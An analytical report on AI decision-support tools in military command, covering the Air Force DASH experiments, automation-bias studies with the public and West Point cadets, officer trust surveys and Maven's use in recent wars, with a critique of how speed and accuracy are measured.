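DASH 1 came closest to testing orientation. Its task, "perceive actionable entity", was to work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable toward something in the picture. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* explains that this entity could be a friendly, hostile or unidentified unit, an event or a relationship. The right response might be to attack, rescue or resupply. The task starts with interpreting the picture but extends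 into the decide stage, because it ends with recommended actions.

In an Air Force DASH sprint, American and Canadian battle managers tested software written by four company teams and one military team. They first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. An official Air Force article, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), gives the initial results. Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge described its errors as "on par with human error" but gave no rate.

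Because the battle managers always used the software second, practice may explain part of the gain. Suppose a decision took 14 minutes in the first scenario and 2 minutes in the second. If practice alone would have cut it to 10 minutes, the software made the crew five times faster, not seven. Organizers could separate the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

At the same error rate, more output also means more errors. If a crew makes 10 recommendations and 2 are wrong, software with the same error rate that makes 30 will get 6 wrong. The valid recommendations triple from 8 to 24, but somebody has to find 6 bad ones instead of 2.

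Later sprints moved further into the decide stage. The table gives the main published figures for all three experiments in 2025.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April | Find what calls for action, and which actions are possible | No time published | Seven times faster | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options | Errors on par with people; one company's tool about 70% valid |
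| DASH 3, September | Plan courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |

Two officers gave different speed gains for DASH 2. A Space Force general quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gave times of 8 seconds and 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the experiments, put the gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The figures may differ because the general was timing the software's calculation and Ohlund was timing a longer process. A commander needs to know how long it takes until a person has chosen an option.

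The number of options is also a poor measure of usefulness. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem. Someone who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes per problem, longer than the 16 minutes people took without software. The software ranked its options, so a crew would look at only the first few. The most useful measure of quality would therefore be how often the top-ranked option was valid, but the Air Force has not published that figure.

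Some of the errors were easy to overlook. One tool recommended an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that tools sometimes failed to recognize a message. A crew that knows about the cloud can reject the bad recommendation, but if a tool misses a message, the crew may never get a recommendation to check.

DASH 3 gave American, Canadian and British crews an hour to work on unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the 97 and 48 percent figures and adds that the organizers saw no hallucinations. Ohlund explained why the comparison favored the software in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved other kinds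 of forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and they forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.

The company with the best tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand, and the one-minute figure excludes that work. The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools. If six tools each produced 20 plans, and every plan had a 70 percent chance of being right, the highest score would average a little over 80 percent through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent, though. The result is good evidence that software can apply a large set of clean, unfamiliar data more reliably than a stressed crew can, but weaker evidence about experienced staffs working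 on familiar problems.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three AI tools that identified objects, matched capabilities to them and planned courses of action. One battle manager said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that with the software his team could finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. Connecting tools also lets errors accumulate. If each of three steps is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. The crew may then receive a sensible plan for an object that the software misidentified in the first step.

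### When only part of the loop gets faster

Suppose a headquarters takes 12 hours to go through the OODA loop and spends 10 of them observing and orienting. Software makes those two stages 100 times faster, which cuts the 10 hours to 6 minutes. Deciding and acting still take 2 hours, so the whole cycle takes 2.1 hours and is about 5.7 times faster, not 100. In general, if software speeds up a share f of the cycle by a factor k, the whole cycle speeds up by

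S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is 10/12 and k is 100. Even infinitely fast software could make this cycle only six times faster, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

Deciding and acting take 95 percent of the new cycle, up from 17 percent of the old one. Making the software another ten times faster would save only about five minutes, while cutting an hour from deciding and acting would nearly halve the cycle, to 1.1 hours. A headquarters that judges itself by speed will therefore look for savings in legal review, approval and the commander's own deliberation.

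The commander's time between decisions also shrinks from 10 hours to six minutes, which leaves no long interval in which to sleep, question subordinates and follow events as the staff pieces them together. The headquarters could instead keep the 12-hour rhythm and give the commander almost ten extra hours to think, as supporters of automation hope. But the battle manager's account from May 2026 describes doing five or six tasks in place of one, rather than doing one task more carefully.

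If the staff spent an hour checking the software's interpretation, the cycle would take 3.1 hours and still be 3.9 times faster than before. The Air Force is exploring a different arrangement that would leave most of the orienting to the computer. As Ohlund described it in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the computer would make, prioritize and sequence all the recommendations for a person "who will then just make some final decisions".

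Much of the remaining time goes to coordination rather than judgment, and AI has hardly touched that coordination. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two examples. One is the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process for planning each day's air missions. Staffs spend 12 hours on objectives, 24 on developing targets, 30 on choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, and 6 on writing the order, which goes out 12 hours before flying starts. Because target development overlaps with the choice of weapons by 12 hours, the cycle would still take 60 hours even if software developed every target instantly.

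The other example is ammunition. Artillery that finds targets faster runs out of shells sooner, and CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. To resupply the guns, planners have to forecast demand, learn what each unit has left, order more and find a safe route for the trucks. They coordinate by voice, email and chat, and unit supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets, so it could help forecast demand.

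Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco forecast that AI could bring savings here as large as the corps's reduction from 2,000 people to 20, but the systems they propose don't exist. They expect the main obstacle to be access to data, much of which individual units keep in their own spreadsheets and slides.

All Marine units have had to use the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), a Maven application for situation reports, since July 7, 2026, according to *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026). Marines enter structured data points instead of writing a narrative, and the software combines them on a dashboard for commanders. This should save a lot of copying and make reports easier to compare. But a form with fields for the number, type and direction of vehicles may have no place for a detail such as the bedding on the night column. The Marine Corps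 could find out what gets lost by reporting the same events in both formats and comparing what two headquarters learn from them.

### Measuring what commanders understand

Researchers can already test this with the freeze-probe technique, which *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes. They stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays, ask participants about the situation and compare the answers with what was really happening. The questions can cover all three of Endsley's levels. For the column at night, researchers might ask how many vehicles are on the road, who is in them and where they will be at 03:00.

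A cheaper method is to have people rate their own awareness afterward. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) distinguishes this perceived awareness from the factual awareness that a freeze test measures, and gives the formula for a common rating scale:

score = U − (D − S)

U is the person's rating of their understanding, D is the demand on their attention and S is the attention they have available. Suppose an officer rates U at 14, D at 15 and S at 20, for a score of 14 − (15 − 20) = 19. If software reduces D to 9, the score rises to 25, although the officer understands no more than before. An officer who is sure that a column of families is an enemy reserve may also rate their understanding highly.

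This matters for DASH because its researchers have concentrated on performance and workload. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) reports that they were analyzing workload data again in July 2026. It quotes the laboratory's lead scientist for DASH as saying that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but gives no figures. None of the published DASH results includes a freeze test or any other measure of what the battle managers understood.

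When a person writes valid recommendations, they are indirect evidence that the person understands the situation, because it is hard to choose a sensible action after misreading the situation, but recommendations written by software mostly show how well the software works.

Freezes interrupt the task and are hard to fit into live exercises, but DASH runs in a simulator, which organizers could easily pause.

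*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes two older DARPA programs that did measure awareness. In the first, from 2004 to 2007, soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought a simulated battle against military professionals. Researchers recorded the true state of the battle, how much the soldiers could have known from the available data, and how much they showed they knew by what they said and did.

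This design can separate failures of the sensors from failures of the people using them. Suppose there are 20 enemy vehicles, the sensors find 16, and the commander knows about 12 of those. The sensors missed four vehicles, and they found another four that the commander didn't know about, a problem that better sensors alone would not fix.

The other program, RAID, tested software that estimated where hidden enemy fighters were, what they intended and what they would do next. Human commanders led both sides. In half the wargames, a human staff made these estimates for the American side's commander, and in the other half the software made them instead. Researchers compared the accuracy of the estimates. A modern version could also pause the game to check what the commander understood from each estimate.

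### Conditions that exercises leave out

In a wargame, a live opponent can hide forces or stage a false attack, but the published accounts of DASH don't describe an opponent trying to fool the software. Even a determined opponent in an exercise has to follow the organizers' rules and has only days to prepare, while a real enemy may have years.

The DASH crews worked at one site in Las Vegas, while a wartime headquarters would depend on links that an enemy can jam or destroy. Organizers could reproduce a damaged network by cutting the links halfway through a scenario. After crews had used the software for several months, organizers could also repeat the test without it to see whether the crews had lost skill at reading a situation themselves.

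DASH 3 also left out outdated records. People and software worked from the same briefing, prepared for the scenario. In a real headquarters, records go out of date. If 1 percent of the buildings on a list change their use each month, about 11 percent will have changed after a year. An exercise whose records are all correct can't show whether a staff would notice outdated ones.

An exercise also can't reproduce the consequences of a mistake. Scarlet Dragon's crews fired at practice targets, so a wrong choice killed nobody. Scoring can partly correct for this by penalizing errors. In the earlier example, people made 8 valid recommendations and 2 wrong ones, while software made 24 valid and 6 wrong. If each valid recommendation earns one point and each wrong one that nobody catches loses five, people score −2 and the software scores −6, even though it made three times as many valid recommendations.

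Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses the body counts of the Vietnam War to warn about relying on volume. American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and the totals didn't measure the enemy's determination. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success. Measuring options per hour could distort behavior in a similar way if companies compete for contracts on that number.

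The Air Force plans to give future DASH crews more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which will make it harder to score recommendations as valid or invalid. Freeze questions would still work, because the organizers would know who was really in the vehicles.

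## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice

When software gives a crew a wrong recommendation, the crew is the last check on it, and the Air Force has published no figures on how often crews catch these errors. Researchers have studied the problem in simpler settings by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how many follow it.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, as when an officer orders fire on a column of families because the software labeled them "reinforcements". It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as when an officer ignores a road because no symbol appeared on it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting output that the person should have followed. Automation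 bias and algorithm aversion have both contributed to real shoot-downs, and an officer can be prone to both at once.

Whether someone should follow advice depends on how good their own judgment is. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability a, the advice is right with probability d, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the advice is right is

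P = d(1 − a) / (d(1 − a) + a(1 − d))

This is greater than one half whenever d is greater than a. If advice is right 70 percent of the time, a person who is right 52 percent of the time should follow it when they disagree, because it will be right in 68 percent of their disagreements. A person who is right 77 percent of the time should ignore it, because it will be right in only 41 percent of theirs. Two equally sensible people can therefore treat the same advice differently, which makes the experiments harder to interpret.

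### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Survey companies collected the answers in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by comparing its features with a guide. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, most participants received a second opinion, which the researchers attributed to an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Participants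 could then keep their answer or change it.

The researchers wrote all the advice and randomized whether it was right. The advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions, regardless of how the adviser was described. Participants didn't know that an "extensively tested" adviser was therefore no more accurate than an unfinished one.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their main result is that people with some background changed their answers most often after advice from the "AI". The predicted switching rate was 20 percent for people with no background, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for people at the top of the scale. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

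The data support the rise in switching better than the full fall. The fitted model has coefficients of 1.289 for the background score and −1.547 for its square. If the switching rate is 20 percent at a score of 0, it falls to 16 percent only at a score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.86, where the model gives about 19 percent, so it predicts that the most knowledgeable participants would switch about as often as people who knew nothing about AI.

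Switching can also be a good use of advice, as when someone corrects a wrong answer. Among people who had done poorly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn found that the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose with AI background from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This is stronger evidence that background knowledge helps than the switching curve, because it shows that people with more background were better at choosing when to switch.

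People who were good at the task also relied less on the "AI". Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after getting its advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every round wrong.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The researchers hypothesized that cadets might either rely on machines too much because they expect to fight at high speed, or rely on them less because their education covers the limits of AI.

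The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone made ten identifications.

The paper measures switching in two ways and doesn't explain why one set of figures is about twice the other. The table lists the two sets separately.

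| Measure | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer (comparison of types of advice) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| The same, adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| The same, adviser described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| The same, advice from an "AI" | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| The same, advice from a "human analyst" | 6.1% | 11.1% |
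| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

By both measures of switching, cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often than the public. They were also less than half as likely to follow wrong advice from the "AI". The researchers calculated the error rates from the easier rounds only, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture.

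Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that West Point teaches justified confidence, or expectations that match a system's real accuracy. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. A company could therefore make careful officers rely more on its product by calling it "extensively tested", without making it more accurate.

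The rates for rejecting right advice are almost identical, but they probably combine rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and rounds in which the cadet did not. Four of the experiment's nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received it in about 524 of those rounds. The paper counts 516, which suggests that it included every easier round with AI advice.

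The advice would have been right in about 258 of those rounds, and the paper counts 229 rejections. That would mean cadets rejected right advice 89 percent of the time, which is hard to believe when they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right on their own. Many of the 229 must have been cases where a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

A rough correction changes the comparison. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, about 59 of the 258 cadet answers disagreed with correct advice, and cadets rejected the advice in 30 of those cases, or about half. The same calculation for the public, who got 52 percent right during practice, gives 304 rejections in 382 disagreements, or 80 percent. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed accuracy. If time pressure cut the cadets' accuracy to 65 percent, their rejection rate would be 68 percent. The published totals are therefore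 not enough to determine whether the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate distrust of the "AI" from confidence in a first answer.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

The obvious explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Members of the public were right 52 percent of the time during practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by following advice. The cadets were right 77 percent of the time, so they had good reason to trust their own judgment.

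Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's, even after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI. This makes skill a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because five practice rounds measure skill poorly. If every member of the public had exactly a 52 percent chance of getting each round right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 0.22. The actual standard deviation was 0.25, so most of the variation could be luck, and adjusting for the scores would account for only part of any real difference in skill.

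The adjusted analysis also gives little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but in the combined sample, people with higher scores were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 survey. But something else about West Point, such as practice at making decisions under pressure, could explain the result equally well.

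Another problem is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of current technology. That is true of the first answer, but switching may have depended on what people understood by "AI algorithm", which may have changed after three years of widely used chatbots. Researchers could check this cheaply by repeating the public survey.

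The cadets also volunteered. If the 293 who didn't complete the survey would have followed wrong advice as often as the public, the rate for the whole course would be about 14 percent instead of 8.3. That would still be below the public's 18.2 percent, but by less than half as much. The cadets' 8.3 percent rate also comes from only 20 errors.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers didn't train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants, reservists and officers who left school before such courses existed may behave more like the public, or do worse.

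The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that well-educated future officers who can check a picture for themselves follow wrong advice less often than young civilians do, though they still follow it about one time in twelve.

### From one aircraft to a whole map

The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice. On a common operational picture like Maven's, the software has usually boxed and labeled an object before the analyst looks at it. Someone who has committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, so the experiment may underestimate how often analysts accept a wrong label that they see first.

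The experiment also measured only errors of commission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the absence of advice misleads people. Much of a map is blank, and an empty road may mean that nothing is there, that no sensor covered it or that the software discarded a detection below its threshold. Researchers could test errors of omission by giving staffs a map that omits a real vehicle, along with video that shows it, and counting how many staffs notice.

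The advice also came one item at a time, on a question with only two possible answers. In a fused picture, by contrast, one mislabeled aircraft can influence how the staff interprets the aircraft around it. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of reassuring results. A commander can learn little from a low error rate with single labels about how people use a written summary of 200 reports.

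Organizations can also cause over-reliance even when the individual is not biased. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders. A soldier who would have rejected a bad label in the survey might accept it under such procedures. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

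### What people lose when they only monitor

People tend to become slower at taking over a task when they switch from doing it to watching a machine do it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* calls this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An operator supervising a system that very rarely fails has few reasons to process new information, and may then struggle to understand a failure or choose a response.

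Researchers who study automation usually divide it into four kinds: acquiring information, analyzing it, recommending a decision and carrying out an action. These correspond roughly to Boyd's four stages. The degree of automation rises as the machine does more of the work and as it moves into the later stages. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, summarize a meta-analysis which consistently found that as the degree of automation increased, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situational awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Psychologists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

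Griffiths and colleagues tested part of this trade-off with 204 students in a simulation of air traffic control. The students watched aircraft cross a sector and had to prevent any pair from coming too close. Half had software that highlighted every pair flying at the same altitude on converging paths, but they still had to work out which pairs would come too close. The other half had software that found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

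Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones it missed than students whose software only highlighted conflicts. In that time, an aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed shown in the simulation, covers about 3.2 kilometers, roughly a third of the required separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the conflicts the software missed they caught, but the students who got only highlights raised more false alarms.

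The result is a reason for armed forces to prefer software that marks what deserves attention and leaves a person to project what will happen next. The highlighting software helped the students with observing and the early part of orienting, but they predicted the aircraft's positions themselves. The experiment didn't measure situational awareness, so it can't show that lost awareness caused the delay. The participants were students, and their software failed about every 15 minutes. A more reliable system would give people less practice at taking over and less reason to keep watching.

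In an experiment described in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, people who used an automatically proposed route did better on the task than people who chose their own, but they had significantly less awareness of the situation. A good planning tool could have the same effect on a headquarters, and exercise scores would show only the improvement.

On a ten-point scale, each one-point rise in workload above a student's usual level also cut the odds of catching a missed conflict by a factor of about 1.75. A similar rise in fatigue cut them by a factor of 1.4. Higher trust in the software was associated with better detection of its failures, possibly because those students had learned when it was likely to fail. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down. Until researchers explain the difference, commanders have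 no good reason to assume that less trust makes people more vigilant.

### When better software makes people check less

A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, because an analyst who has confirmed 500 correct labels in a row has learned that checking rarely changes anything.

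Better software can reduce the total number of mistakes even if the analyst stops checking it. Suppose software gets 10 of every 100 labels wrong and an analyst catches six of them, so four wrong labels get through. If an upgrade reduces the software's errors to two and the analyst stops checking, two wrong labels get through instead of four.

Relying on the software becomes dangerous when its accuracy suddenly drops. If enemy decoys push the error rate back to 10 in 100, an analyst who no longer checks will miss all 10 errors. A staff is most exposed when conditions change after months in which relying on the software worked well, and the average error rate from those months would not predict the drop in accuracy.

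To show this effect, researchers would need to give participants accurate advice for weeks, then introduce a few errors without warning and count how many the participants catch. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong, as in the aircraft surveys, can't show it.

### What officers say about trust

Surveys of serving officers measure attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the services' future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and, after each one, rated their trust from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. The survey produced nearly 100 high-quality responses, according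 to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's plainer account of the work for the Modern War Institute.

Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. On the original scale, that is about 3.4 against 3.7, so even fully autonomous systems scored slightly above neutral. Precision made a similar difference, with average trust of 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least. Officers trusted AI about 0.07 more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths in the survey.

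These officers were not opposed to AI in the observe stage, and they wanted people to keep some control. But the survey provides less evidence about orientation than its title suggests. Its scenario concerned "a new AI-enabled military technology" that Army forces used for purposes including strikes, protection and relaying communications. No question covered whether officers would believe a machine's assessment of an enemy's intentions. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from the battlefield to strategic decisions, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should run a survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. The survey also used a convenience sample, which doesn't represent the US military.

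In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. When they join a headquarters, younger officers may therefore be more tolerant of misidentified targets than their commanders.

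None of this shows what either group would do with a wrong label on a screen. An officer who says that people must stay in control may still approve every recommendation during a busy night. The West Point study measured both attitudes and behavior, and its results give some reason for caution about inferring one from the other. Cadets and the public had almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Individual trust scores didn't significantly predict those errors either. A commander checking whether a staff relies on software too much should plant errors and count how many the staff catches, instead of using a questionnaire.

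### Training and display designs

Few remedies have a measured effect. The clearest effect was in the air traffic simulation, where people handled the software's failures 12.1 seconds faster when it highlighted possible conflicts than when it resolved them, although highlighting also led to more false alarms. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a display that marks an unusual convoy and shows the reports behind it without stating the convoy's purpose.

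*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* tested how a vehicle should alert its crew. The rate of correct responses rose by 4.75 percent in one comparison and 6.08 percent in another when cues came through two channels instead of sound alone. The researchers also measured how wide people's eyes were open, but this measure is hard to interpret because eye opening narrowed both with the two-channel cues, which improved awareness, and under high automation, where the researchers took it as a sign that people had relaxed. The correct responses are better evidence, and they show that crews took in more of the information the vehicle gave them. Two-channel cues would also make crews more likely to take in wrong information.

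Other designs help people catch up after an interruption. Researchers gave operators controlling several drones either a short replay of recent events or a timeline with bookmarks. A staff officer returning to a map could use the same tools to see when a convoy first appeared and which report changed its label.

Explanations seem to help only if they lead people to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found designs worked best when they made users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. So telling an analyst that the software "detected a missile tube" may do less good than providing a button that opens the original image, or requiring the analyst to record their own identification before the label appears.

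The evidence on training is the weakest, because the comparison between West Point and the public can't isolate the effect of any course. A proper trial would randomly assign officers to a course on AI errors or an equally long course on something else, then test both groups on the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Each group would need to make about 175 decisions on wrong advice for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 18 to 8 percent in how often officers follow it, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each officer received five wrong recommendations, each group would need 35 officers, or somewhat more because the same person's decisions tend to be similar.

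The trial would also have to count how often officers who initially disagreed with correct advice went on to reject it. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations and 90 are correct. A course that teaches general suspicion might lead officers to reject three more of the ten wrong recommendations but also nine more of the correct ones. Those officers would make fewer automation-bias errors but worse decisions overall.

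## AI-built battlefield pictures in recent wars

AI-built battlefield pictures are harder to check in a war than in an experiment, where researchers know the right answers. A staff may never learn who was in a vehicle it attacked, and governments keep secret much of what they do learn. Most public evidence comes from commanders, companies that sell the software, unnamed officers and outside groups that count strikes and casualties. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review covering Project Maven, Ukraine and Gaza, warns that outsiders struggle to identify what part an AI decision support system played in a particular attack.

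Even the military sometimes can't tell whether AI helped find a particular target. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped find them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

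Airwars, a British-based group that monitors civilian harm, asked whether AI had contributed to his death. According to its report *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. A command that doesn't record which strikes relied on the software can't compare their error rate with that of other strikes.

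### Maven's spread from 2017 to 2026

Maven began as an experiment in searching drone video. Operators were going through footage frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment, according to Newsmax. General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts to process it. Software that searches such material can help a staff observe more, even if the software cannot interpret the material.

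Google was the first major AI supplier, but it did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Manson told Democracy Now! that another early supplier, the New York startup Clarifai, had previously used its software to recognize cakes for a wedding blog. The first algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Palantir then built the Smart System to show the algorithms' detections alongside other data, and the XVIII Airborne Corps developed it through the exercises that began in 2020.

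By 2025 the system had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licenses, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the system would become a program of record, which gives it regular funding from Congress. Manson reported that the change would happen by the end of September.

In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access to Maven, but only through a secret network. About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August 2026 training summit. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of October 1, 2026 then opened it to every command, including the reserves, on any network its members may use.

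This growth shows that commanders want the system and that the Pentagon is willing to pay for it. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because the user count includes Marines who file situation reports in Maven as well as analysts who use it to identify launchers. Wider use also makes an error in shared data more harmful, since more headquarters will see it.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known systems do different jobs. Delta is a shared online map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers and informants. Kropyva is a tablet application that shows gunners friendly and enemy positions and helps them calculate how to aim. GIS Arta takes the coordinates of a reported target and passes them to a suitable artillery unit. Delta therefore contributes most to observing and orienting, while GIS Arta mainly helps Ukrainian forces decide and act.

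Much of this needs no AI. GIS Arta's developers have said that it cut the time from reporting a target to firing from about 20 minutes to one. A truck moving at 18 kilometers an hour covers 6 kilometers in 20 minutes and 300 meters in one, so the saving would matter a great deal. But it would come mostly from replacing radio calls and manual calculations. GIS Arta also passes on a spotter's mistakes faster, such as a bus reported as a troop carrier.

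Recognition software contributed more directly through American help. After Russia's invasion in 2022, US teams used Maven to search for Russian equipment and sent Ukraine what they called "points of interest". They avoided naming targets because the United States didn't want to become a direct participant in the war. Ukrainian officers then had to decide what each point was and whether to attack it. In one case Manson described to Democracy Now!, the Americans reported what they believed was a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

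Manson's sources told her that the Americans could find such launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. This is plausible because the United States had more satellites and many more analysts, but those advantages also make it hard to tell how much the software contributed. The 18-minute case is one success, and nobody has published how many points of interest turned out to be something else or how many launchers the Americans missed.

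The war also showed the limits of automatic recognition. Besides the problems with snow and foliage described earlier, Airwars says that decoys are an obstacle for Maven and that the system's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where weather quickly changes the landscape. Camouflage nets and trees hide the outlines and shadows that a model uses to recognize a vehicle. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike on the school in Minab.

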